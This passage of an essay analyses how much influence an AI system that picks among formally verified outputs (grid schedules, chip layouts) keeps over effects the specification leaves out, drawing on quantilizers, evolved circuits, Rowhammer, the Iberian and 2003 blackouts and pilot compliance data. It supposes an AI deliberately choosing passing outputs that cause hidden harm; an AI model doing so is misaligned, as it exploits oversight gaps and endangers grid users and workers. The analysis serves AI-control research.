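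Engineers can remove some ties by having software treat several identical plants as a single large one, so that it doesn't search through interchangeable schedules. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *Exploiting Identical Generators in Unit Commitment*, give conditions under which this can be done. *A Tight Unit Aggregation for Unit Commitment to Eliminate Symmetry* (2025) reports that a similar method shortens computing time without making the solution worse. But the resulting schedule may call for four out of five plants without specifying which four. Someone still has to decide, and plants that are identical in the model may be in different towns and have crews of different sizes. A published rotation would determine which plants run, so the AI system would not make that choice.

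Any fixed rule has side effects of its own. For example, a rule that favors plants with low numbers will give their crews more night shifts year after year. The advantage is that the pattern is public and the AI system can't change it, so the crews know what to object to.

Tightening the cost tolerance also reduces the number of passing schedules, but it takes more computing time. Eldridge and colleagues note that it is often impractical for the software to prove that a schedule is the cheapest. Even a tolerance of zero leaves exact ties. In one of their examples, the cheapest solution runs four of five identical plants, so five schedules are equally cheap.

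A very tight tolerance can also rule out solutions that people would prefer. Viens and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which only one solution scores 100, the maximum, on the main objective, and it scores 1 on a secondary concern. Accepting 99 on the main objective would allow 100 on the secondary one, and a slightly different constraint would have allowed 100 on both. When the cost data are only accurate to within 1%, a tolerance of 0.001% lets errors in the data determine the schedule, and anyone who supplies the data gains some of the influence that the AI system has lost.

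### Letting people or a lottery choose

People could also make the choice among passing outputs themselves. Viens and colleagues suggest generating the alternatives and then ranking them by concerns the original model left out, such as pollution or fuel availability. A simulation or a regulatory committee could do the ranking. This is attractive because the equally cheap solutions may include both the best and the worst for a secondary concern, so improving on that concern may add no cost.

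No committee can rank a million schedules, however, and whoever draws up a shortlist has a good deal of influence over the result. A formal second objective, such as minimizing overtime, works for any number of schedules. But engineers then have to model overtime, and people have to agree that it matters more than, say, noise near the plants. If some schedules tie on both objectives, the AI system can still influence whatever neither objective covers by choosing among them.

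A trusted program can draw one of the passing outputs at random, which requires no agreement about what matters. The probability of E is then m, instead of anything up to N × m. The AI system must not control the random numbers, and ideally it shouldn't supply the list of candidates either. If it proposes k different outputs, it can propose the k worst. Their probabilities of E add up to at most N × m, so a random draw from the list leads to E with probability at most N × m / k. For a list of 100 out of 1,024 outputs, with m again at 1 in a million, that is about 1 in 100,000. This limit is a hundred times lower than when the system chooses alone, but ten times higher than the probability for a random draw from all the passing outputs.

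*New paper* (2015), from the AI safety organization MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a design that relies on the same arithmetic. A quantilizer ranks the options by the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q, because the top-ranked option may be bad for things the goal doesn't mention. The probability of E is at most m/q, so picking from the top 10% can raise the risk at most tenfold, however many options there are.

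Random selection would make schedules harder for plant owners to predict, although the variation would also help researchers measure side effects. A random pick is also only as good as a typical passing output. That hardly matters for schedules within 0.1% of the lowest cost, but a typical layout that just satisfies a chip's design rules may be slow and waste power. The specification for chips would have to require good performance before random selection became acceptable. Drawing fairly from a set that nobody can list is also a hard computing problem.

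### Aiming at a side effect

The risk reaches N × m only if the system selects for E, which requires a reason to favor E and knowledge of which output causes it. A scheduling program with no information about repair crews can't deliberately pick the schedule that exhausts them. If its choices are unrelated to E, its risk is about m, the same as if a lottery chose the output. In the example with 1,024 outputs, the two systems' risks differ by a factor of about a thousand under the same specification.

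In intermediate cases, a system may optimize for something correlated with E, though not for E itself. For example, if developers retrain a scheduling system on which of its past schedules operators accepted unchanged, it could learn to propose schedules that look familiar, including ones that rely on the same worn plants every week. Its choices would then be related to the condition of those plants, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning them.

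A system's past behavior may not reveal which kind it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, warns that a sufficiently rich set of options is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies, and that this problem may appear only once the system searches well enough to find them. If a weak scheduler has run for ten years without problems, that is therefore limited evidence about a much stronger successor, even if the specification hasn't changed.

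The bound also requires a trustworthy value for m. *Embedded Agency* compares random choice to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but also asks how anyone would estimate the error rate. Testing can't realistically provide the estimate for rare events. At one random draw a day, it would take more than 8,000 years without the event to show with 95% confidence that m is below 1 in a million. Historical records can't provide it either, because operators didn't choose past schedules at random from all those that would have passed. Estimating m for rare events therefore requires an argument about how schedules could cause them, which in turn requires some idea of the omitted variables.

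None of the remedies helps with a side effect that all passing outputs share. Suppose every workable schedule in a cold January runs the same old plant around the clock, which gives its crew a 5% chance of a serious accident. A uniqueness proof, a lottery or a tie-breaking rule would leave that chance at 5%. Lowering it would require changing the specification, building another plant or hiring more people.

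## Physical effects that design checks and grid models leave out

Some of the effects that all passing outputs share come from the equipment. The argument for negligible influence assumes that engineers understand silicon, generators and power lines well enough to model every effect that matters. This assumption is easier to test than claims about people, because equipment failures leave measurements and investigators publish reports on them. It holds up fairly well for chips, with one serious exception, and less well for grids, although grid engineers have rarely misunderstood the physics.

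### What the chip checks calculate

Before a factory makes the masks for a chip, the layout goes through a series of checks called sign-off. Each check uses a few quantities and leaves out the rest.

| Check | What it represents | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Widths, gaps and overlaps of shapes | Anything electrical |
| Layout against schematic | Which components the wires connect, and the components' sizes | How strong or fast the signals are |
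| Logical equivalence | Zeros and ones | Voltage, time and position |
| Timing | Delays, from the resistance and capacitance of the wires | Whether the signals carry the right values |
| Power | Currents, heat and the voltage lost along supply wires | Patterns of use other than the assumed ones |

The logical equivalence check compares the final circuit with the designers' original description. It is the check closest to a mathematical proof because it covers every possible input, but a circuit can pass it and still be far too slow.

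Most of the physics is in the timing check. The software estimates how long each signal takes, accounting for interference from signals in neighboring wires. It repeats the calculation for unfavorable combinations of conditions, such as slow transistors, low supply voltage and high temperature. The layout must pass under all of them, so engineers don't need to know which conditions a particular chip will meet.

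None of the five checks models outside radio waves, cosmic rays, or how using one component a hundred thousand times affects the charge stored in another. Specialist tools cover some of these effects for chips where designers expect them to matter. Designers can leave these effects out of the five checks because they use only a small part of what transistors can do. They use a clock, restrict feedback loops and keep components apart, and under those restrictions zeros and ones describe the circuit accurately.

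### Circuits that evolved without design rules

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment without the restrictions. It used a reconfigurable chip, whose components, or cells, a computer can rewire in an instant. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with 100 cells, no clock and no outside components. Many people thought this couldn't be done, because the periods of the tones are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond.

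An evolutionary algorithm started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a wiring of the 100 cells. The computer loaded every wiring onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored how much the output voltage differed between the two frequencies. Higher-scoring wirings had more offspring in the next generation, with some recombination and mutation. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly.

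Thompson fixed cells at constant values and found that only 32 affected the circuit's performance. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that it interacted with the rest of the circuit through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A check that only traces connections would have classed this cell as irrelevant.

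The circuit worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but made mistakes at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the frequency. Ten of 20 runs came within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The scoring formula rewarded strong signals even if they were only noise, since evolution had trouble getting started otherwise. The radio signal was also steady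 enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

Even the real oscillators were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance failed to oscillate. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

These experiments are weak evidence about layouts that have passed sign-off, because neither experiment had design rules. Thompson remarks that, to keep digital logic a valid model, a digital designer must avoid many of the arrangements evolution was free to use. The usual checks would have rejected the tone circuit for its unclocked feedback loops alone.

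Both algorithms also scored circuits on real hardware. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences that the experimenter put into it. An AI system that searches for layouts with ordinary design software has the same limitation. Its scores don't reflect whether a layout exploits unmodeled physics, so any such effect would be an accident, about as likely as in a random layout that passes the checks.

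This would change if developers trained the system on measurements from finished chips. Thompson's run of 5,000 generations took about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. Factories take weeks or months to make a chip, so nobody could repeat that search with manufactured layouts. But the search is feasible on reconfigurable chips, and an AI system that controls a live power grid would receive new measurements every few seconds.

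### Memory that changes when a program reads its neighbor

A much more serious problem for the premise turned up in ordinary computer memory. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) studied DRAM, the main memory in almost all modern computers (Mutlu 2023, *Retrospective*). DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer has to refresh every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. To read a cell, the computer first opens the whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along the row.

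Repeatedly opening and closing one row of memory makes cells in nearby rows leak charge faster, and some lose their contents before the next refresh. Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers and found such errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. The weakest cells failed after 139,000 openings, about a ninth of the 1.28 million that are possible between refreshes at one opening about every 50 nanoseconds. In the worst cases, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

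They also wrote a short program that needed no special privileges. It alternated between reading two addresses in different rows, which forced the memory to keep opening and closing both rows. On one Intel processor, this flipped almost 23,000 bits in a two-gigabyte module. Reading a single address flipped none, because its row stayed open.

Unlike the evolved circuits, these DRAM chips were commercial products. Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that neighboring cells could disturb each other. They improved the isolation between cells and screened finished chips for errors, but faulty chips still reached customers.

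The discovery also affects proofs about software, which normally assume that reading memory changes nothing and that writing changes only the address written to. Both assumptions were false for most of the modules. A program could therefore alter another program's data despite a correct proof that it never does.

Ordinary programs rarely open the same memory rows a hundred thousand times within 64 milliseconds, so a typical verified program would probably be harmless. But someone who knows about the effect can write a harmful one, so the choice effect can be large even if the average risk is tiny. Unlike with the evolved circuits, the necessary knowledge has been public for more than a decade.

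### What a power schedule leaves out

Unit commitment deals with active power, the kind that does useful work, usually in hourly steps. More detailed versions include the flow through each transmission line but commonly treat voltages as constant. A grid can fail within seconds because of effects that such a model leaves out.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering any net energy. If the grid produces more reactive power than the equipment absorbs, the voltage rises. Lightly loaded power lines produce more than they absorb, so voltage can rise when less power is flowing. Groups of generators hundreds of kilometers apart can also oscillate, speeding up and slowing down against each other. Most equipment also has protection settings, which disconnect it to avoid damage when voltage or frequency reaches a set limit.

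Grid operators study these effects separately. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US research institute for the power industry, describes how day-ahead voltage studies work. The software needs models of the generators' controls, the transformers that adjust voltage, the protection of solar and wind plants, the response of customers' equipment to voltage, and the combined behavior of small generators on local networks. If the voltage looks hard to control, the operator may switch on plants that the cheapest schedule had left off. Only some operators run a comparable day-ahead study of oscillations. A proof about unit commitment alone would cover neither voltage nor oscillations, and extending it to them would require accurate information about much equipment that the grid operator doesn't own.

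### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind. A panel of 49 experts convened by the association published its final report in March 2026. AI played no part in the failure, but the report is a good test of how well engineers had modeled the equipment.

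Routine calculations showed no problem beforehand. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the grid was "N-1 secure" all morning, meaning it should have survived the loss of any single line or plant. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which follows the panel's account, reports two bouts of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. Operators calmed them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts (kV), within even the stricter limit used elsewhere in Europe.

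Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, that is,

Q = k × P,

where P is active power, Q is the reactive power absorbed and k is a constant. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10, however high the voltage already is. So the reduction pushed the voltage up just when the grid needed more absorption.

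At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation off the grid. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and almost immediately another 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

The collapse involved only known physics. The panel could simulate it afterwards, and found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented it. The panel also ruled out a popular explanation, that the grid had too little inertia from heavy spinning machines. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe.

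Engineers lacked accurate information beforehand about how the equipment was actually installed and configured. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Anyone could have calculated from these rules that the margin was zero or 5 kV. But ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists, says that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the system. Some plants disconnected below the voltage they were supposed to withstand. Rooftop solar panels, most of which grid operators couldn't monitor or control, also disconnected as the voltage rose.

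This makes it hard to build a cautious model. An engineer who took the limits from the official rules would have assumed that plants stay connected at voltages where some of them trip. The model would have been unsound, and a proof based on it could have been wrong. If the engineer instead assumed in the model that any plant could disconnect at any voltage above 420 kV, perhaps no schedule would pass on a sunny spring day. The practical solution is to inspect the plants' settings, as the panel recommends.

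The daily schedule probably mattered too. EPRI reports that one of two generators assigned to control voltage in the southwest became unavailable the night before, and that the grid operator didn't schedule a replacement. The number of large plants controlling voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, so its criticism of the grid operator should be read with some caution. In a plain unit commitment model, a megawatt from a gas plant near Seville and a megawatt from a solar farm meet demand equally well. Two schedules can cost almost the same but differ greatly in how well the grid holds its voltage. Choosing between them has a choice effect on an omitted variable, voltage control, which in turn affects whether customers get power. Nobody has shown that replacing the generator would have prevented the blackout on 28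 April, and the panel found no single cause.

A monitor would have helped only if it watched the right quantities over the right period. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a repost of a chapter of the final report, describes Europe's criteria for classifying incidents. High voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds before the collapse. The earlier oscillations didn't violate any of the criteria either. These criteria weren't meant as an alarm system, but they show that a reasonable threshold can easily miss a fast failure.

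The automatic backup also worked as designed but did not save the grid. It is meant mainly for power shortages, which lower the frequency, and it responds by disconnecting customers. EPRI points out that disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse.

### One threshold for many solar inverters

An earlier problem in Europe involved an older German standard for the inverters that connect small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, to the grid. Europe's grid runs at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), and the frequency rises when there is too much power. The standard required the inverters to switch off at 50.2 Hz. The rule was sensible for one house. If a local line loses its connection to the main grid, for example, solar panels could keep it live and injure people who work on it, and an unusual frequency is a sign that the connection has been lost.

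By 2012 Germany had about 14,000 megawatts of solar capacity set to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012). The continental grid was normally planned to withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation, and on a sunny day this setting could have removed several times that. Part of the grid had exceeded 50.2 Hz in November 2006, after a disturbance split the continental grid into three areas. ENTSO-E concluded that the same event would have caused a total blackout with the solar capacity installed by 2012.

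The problem was that the inverters would all disconnect together. In an example with partly invented numbers, a million inverters supply 14,000 megawatts in total, and each has a 1% chance of disconnecting on a given day. If they disconnect independently, the grid loses about 140 megawatts a day, give or take 1.4, and hardly anyone notices. If they all disconnect at the same frequency threshold, and the grid has a 1% chance of crossing it each day, the average loss is still 140 megawatts, but it comes from losing nothing on 99 days out of 100 and all 14,000 megawatts on the other. A test of a single inverter would give the same result in both cases.

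Ordinary operation wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Even the largest normal disturbances raised the frequency by only about 0.15 Hz, and ENTSO-E warned that the bad settings could remain hidden as long as no severe disturbance occurred.

Once engineers knew about the thresholds, they could model them. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) simulated the continental grid with each country's settings and checked the model against field measurements. The study concluded that at most 4,500 megawatts of actual production, or around 6,000 megawatts of installed capacity, should be set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. Even after the planned upgrades in Germany and Italy, 8,182 megawatts of capacity would still have had that setting.

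Anybody could have looked up the setting, but changing it in the equipment took years. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a German plan, covered about 315,000 existing installations. pv magazine (2014) reported delays because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and Clean Energy Wire reports that this behavior has been mandatory across Europe since 2018. These changes have made the grid safer.

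### How quickly people notice and correct a fault

Defenders of the premise can point out that engineers did respond to each of these discoveries. They can widen margins, test prototypes and add a check for any effect they have found. The memory problem shows how well this can work. Kim and colleagues proposed that whenever a row opens, the computer should refresh its neighbors with a small probability p. The chance that a neighbor goes through 139,000 openings without a refresh is

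(1 − p)¹³⁹⁰⁰⁰.

If p is 1 in 1,000 (an illustrative value), this is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. The protection adds very little overhead, and it works without exact knowledge of how the rows disturb each other, for which the paper gives only hypotheses. But it requires knowing which rows are neighbors, and it assumes that 139,000 will remain a safe minimum as manufacturers make cells smaller.

But someone had to discover the effect first. *RowHammer* (2016) dates the earliest vulnerable module in the tests to 2010. Intel applied for patents on countermeasures in 2012, and the public paper followed in 2014. People were buying vulnerable memory throughout those years, and nobody can redesign the cells in a computer that has already been sold. A layout error that shows up in the first samples is less serious, because the company can correct the masks before selling anything, though it loses some months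 and a good deal of money.

Comparisons between AI and human layouts don't necessarily test for these effects. Google's comparison of chip blocks relied on design software's estimates of timing, area and power, so it left out any physical effect that the software doesn't model. Finding such an effect would require measurements on finished chips.

A grid failure is usually much easier to notice, because the power goes out. Portugal's grid was fully restored within 12 hours of the blackout, and Spain's by about four the next morning. A bad schedule is also easy to replace the next day. But the underlying fault can last much longer than the outage. The experts took almost eleven months to find the cause, and correcting thousands of protection settings will take longer.

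There were also warnings before the blackout. According to EPRI, the voltage in southwestern Spain jumped by around 20 kV in less than two minutes on 22 April, six days earlier, and fell as fast two days later. Power Magazine reports that the panel found root causes much like those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe and amended two recommendations from that investigation. North Macedonia also had a blackout in May 2025, and ENTSO-E attributed it to high voltage too, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Engineers learn from such events, but it can take years for other countries to change their equipment in response.

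Grid equipment keeps changing. Enlit, an energy industry publication, cites the panel's warning that fewer conventional generators, more inverters and new connections between countries could create new, poorly damped oscillations. A model that engineers validated in 2020 may therefore be unreliable in 2030, even if it had no errors at the start.

For chips, the physical contribution to r, the risk of harm outside the model, is probably small when a layout has passed sign-off and the company has tested samples, unless the AI system can learn from real hardware or already knows of a weakness. For grids, an estimate can start from the Iberian blackout, which ENTSO-E describes as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. One such event in 20 years of daily schedules is about 1 in 7,300 per day, or some 140 times the one-in-a-million bound that a proof might provide. This figure is very rough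 because it rests on a single event. Grids also run that risk without AI, so deploying AI could leave it unchanged or even reduce it. But improving a proof about unit commitment would not reduce the risk. Engineers would have to add voltage and protection settings to the model, and somebody would have to check that the settings in the model match those in the field.

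## Operators who carry out, delay or override a verified output

Many verified outputs are recommendations that reach the equipment only if a control-room operator acts on them. If the operator acts late or does something else, the equipment won't do what the proof assumes. Nobody can look up how an operator will respond, as inspectors can with a solar farm's protection settings.

### Decision support and closed loops

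Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA covers closed loops, which control equipment directly, and decision support, in which a person can still change or ignore a recommendation. It lists firmware for power electronics under control systems and energy dispatch under decision support. Ammann hopes that guarantees will let AI work in domains where people must now oversee every step.

For now, grid operators seem to prefer decision support, partly for legal reasons. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that AI tools for grids need human oversight to comply with the EU's AI Act because grids are critical infrastructure. GAIA, a tool described in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), evaluates safety but leaves the final decision to human dispatchers. GridOptions, one of the first tools of its kind in a working control room, offers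 operators several plans for relieving congested lines and, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), leaves them in full control.

In decision support, an operator decides whether to carry out the AI's recommendation. The argument that unmodeled influence is negligible therefore requires engineers to understand the operator as well as the equipment, and a model that links the recommendation directly to the generator is incomplete.

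The operator can also make the system safer, for example by refusing a recommendation because a repair crew is working on equipment that the model lists as available. A closed loop avoids slow or mistaken responses by operators, but also removes this check.

### What it costs to allow for delay

Engineers can include the operator in the model through nondeterminism, so that the proof covers every response the operator might make. Suppose a power line can carry at most 1,000 megawatts, and its flow is rising by 10 megawatts a minute. The flow stops rising as soon as an operator carries out the recommended action. (The numbers are invented.) The model allows any delay from zero up to some limit of D minutes. Since the longest delay is the worst case, the flow at the start must satisfy

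starting flow + 10 × D ≤ 1,000.

The flow must start at or below 990 megawatts if the operator may take up to 1 minute to act, and at or below 850 megawatts if the operator may take up to 15. Allowing 15 minutes leaves another 140 megawatts of the line's capacity unused, even when the operator acts within seconds.

The proof also depends on the limit being right. If the operator takes 20 minutes instead of 15, a flow that started at 850 megawatts reaches 1,050.

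Lowering the starting flow can't prevent an overload if the operator refuses to act. Starting at 500 megawatts only postpones the overload by 50 minutes. The model must therefore include a fallback that works without the operator, such as a device that automatically lowers a generator's output. If the device stops the rise within a minute, engineers can set it to act at 990 megawatts. If a mistaken action by the operator could double the rise to 20 megawatts a minute, they have to set it to act at 980.

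With such a device, the line could also start close to its limit, which would restore most of the lost capacity. But the proof would rely on the device instead of the operator, and the system would in effect be a closed loop whenever the operator failed to act. The device would also override an operator who had refused for a good reason.

### A proof that includes a pilot

Aviation has both proofs about advice given to people and records of how people respond to it. All large passenger and cargo planes carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues an advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS doesn't fly the plane, so the pilot is supposed to carry out the advisory.

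Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, studied ACAS X, a newer system then in development. For each type of advisory, they worked out where the other plane can be without any risk of a near collision (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). In their model, the pilot can do anything within certain acceleration limits for the first five seconds after most advisories, but must then accelerate toward the advised vertical speed at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. They checked the proofs by computer and compared the results with the system's actual advice, which in some cases fell outside the region they had proved safe.

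The five seconds take up a lot of space. Suppose a plane is flying level and the system tells the pilot to climb. With a typical limit of g/2, the model allows the pilot to accelerate downward at that rate for the full five seconds, which costs about 200 feet. The plane loses another 400 feet or so before the required acceleration of g/4 stops the descent. The total loss is

½ × (g/2) × 5² + (5g/2)² / (2 × g/4) ≈ 600 feet.

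Both terms grow with the square of the delay, so allowing ten seconds would quadruple the loss. On the power line, doubling the delay only doubles the unused capacity.

The proof doesn't cover a pilot who never complies. It also assumes that the other plane keeps a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the second assumption and lets the other pilot act independently, even in ways that make a collision more likely. This is an improvement, but the pilot who receives the advice may need more extreme maneuvers and still has to follow the advice.

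### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) is a study for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organization. It measured compliance using 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The data contained 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and the researchers could judge pilots' responses to 1,032 of them.

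The study measured pilots' compliance in two ways. The strict method compares the plane's vertical speed with the required speed. By this measure, 38% of pilots were following the advisory after eight seconds. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% were being followed at 12 seconds. The lenient method gives pilots five seconds to react and counts them as compliant if they are changing speed quickly enough. Under this method, 55% were complying after eight seconds and 54% after 12. Another 31% were responding too weakly at eight seconds, and 9% weren't responding at all.

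The strict method classed 34% of responses after eight seconds as going in the opposite direction, compared with 1% for the lenient method. Most of that difference probably comes from planes that were told to level off and were still slowing down. But for instructions to climb or descend, at most about a third of pilots fully complied under either method.

The lenient method suggests that allowing more time would not solve the problem. After eight seconds, 35 pilots had not responded to an instruction to climb. The advisory ended for 13 of them before the 12-second mark. Of the other 22, 20 still hadn't responded and two had begun to move the wrong way. At least over those few seconds, most of them were not just slow, so a model with a longer delay would not necessarily cover them.

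The consequences can be serious. Among close encounters with an instruction to descend, the planes passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when the pilot complied and 60 feet apart when the pilot did the opposite, by the strict method. (These averages rest on only four and two encounters, so they are no more than an illustration.)

Pilots can also disable the advice. In two weeks of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS in a mode that issues no avoidance instructions. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode.

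A larger American study gives a better idea of why pilots don't comply. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analyzed 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the plane reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisory calls for 1,500. Even by this looser standard, only 56% responded. When the advisory required the pilot to reverse the plane's vertical motion, 29% responded, which implies a rate of about 71% for all other advisories.

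Many of these pilots may have been right. US crews may disregard an advisory if they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep a safe distance, or if they think complying would be dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of advisories concerned planes that were already safely separated by 500 feet in altitude. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, found that seeing the other plane was the main reason for not following an advisory. The pilots reported not following 15% of advisories, a much lower share than the radar studies suggest. Definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a pilot who responds weakly may well report having complied.

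For verified outputs, the difference between 29% and 71% matters most. Suppose two recommendations are both safe if followed, but one continues what the operator is already doing and the other reverses it. Both would pass verification, yet the operator might be far less likely to carry out the second. An AI system that chooses between them could then have a large choice effect on compliance, and through it on safety. We can't determine exactly how large from the pilot data, because the two kinds of advisory occur in different situations.

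Training can help pilots follow TCAS advisories. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in a simulator that reproduced busy arrivals at Dallas–Fort Worth. The pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, and on average they complied for 96.6% of the advisory's duration. Pritchett and Fleming found a training program effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response increased full compliance, but the share of time in compliance fell sharply for climbs through the other plane's altitude. Airbus now offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight instruments to help crews carry out advisories, which moves TCAS somewhat closer to a closed loop.

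### Grid operators and the blackout of 2003

The pilots' compliance rates don't carry over directly to grid operators, who can ask a colleague and often have minutes to respond, while a pilot has seconds. Comparable figures for grid operators would be more useful, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes AI decision support in their control rooms as still at an early stage.

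The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how long a delay can become. About 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. That afternoon, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and its operators didn't notice for more than an hour. Meanwhile, three major lines failed after sagging into overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Other companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarms and at first discounted the calls.

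The regional coordinator was supposed to provide a second check, but an analyst there had turned off a monitoring tool's automatic updates to correct an error and then forgot to turn them back on.

Rules at the time required operators to return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of such a failure. The uncontrollable cascade began about an hour after the first of the three lines was lost. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented it.

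A model that took its delay limit from the rules would have been unsound that afternoon. The operators didn't know that anything needed doing, so they never considered and rejected a recommendation. A working AI tool with its own data might have warned them, and its deployment effect would then have been very good. But a tool that received the same faulty information as the operators could have failed too.

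### Whether people average out

As with the million households earlier, people's responses to a recommendation average out only if they are close to independent. If 1,000 people respond independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, the total has a standard deviation of √1,000 ≈ 32 megawatts. If each pair of responses has a correlation of 0.1, it is

√(1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × 0.1) ≈ 318 megawatts.

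The grid would then need roughly ten times as much reserve to cover the variation.

When operators receive the same recommendation, their decisions become correlated if something about the recommendation itself affects whether they follow it. For example, they may all find it unfamiliar, or may all have heard that the last one was a mistake. Correlation stays low if operators decide for reasons the others don't share, such as a broken pump at one factory.

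The American pilot data give a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Imagine that 1,000 people all receive the same recommendation at once, and that their compliance depends on its type as much as the pilots' did. About 35% of the time it would ask them to reverse course, and about 290 would comply. Otherwise about 710 would. The average is still around 560, but the total is almost never close to it. If p is the chance that a person complies with a given recommendation, and p̄ is its average over all recommendations, the correlation between two people's responses is

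variance of p / (p̄ × (1 − p̄)) ≈ 0.04 / 0.25 ≈ 0.16.

This is only an illustration, since pilots don't receive advisories in groups of a thousand, but it suggests that 0.1 isn't an extreme assumption.

An average response rate can understate risk even when people respond independently. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters with several models of pilot behavior. Their estimate of collision risk was higher with a separate response rate for each encounter than with the average rate. The average overestimated how often pilots complied in the encounters where compliance helped most.

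Suppose there are two equally common kinds of encounter (again with invented numbers). In the first kind, 90% of pilots comply, and complying prevents 1 collision per 1,000 encounters. In the second, 30% comply, and complying prevents 5 per 1,000. Average compliance is 60% and the average benefit is 3 per 1,000, which suggests that the advice prevents 1.8 collisions per 1,000 encounters. It actually prevents

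(0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 5) / 2 = 1.2.

The average compliance rate is correct, but the estimated benefit is 50% too high. The same could happen on a grid if operators tend to reject unusual recommendations and the unusual ones matter most.

### Trained operators and written procedures

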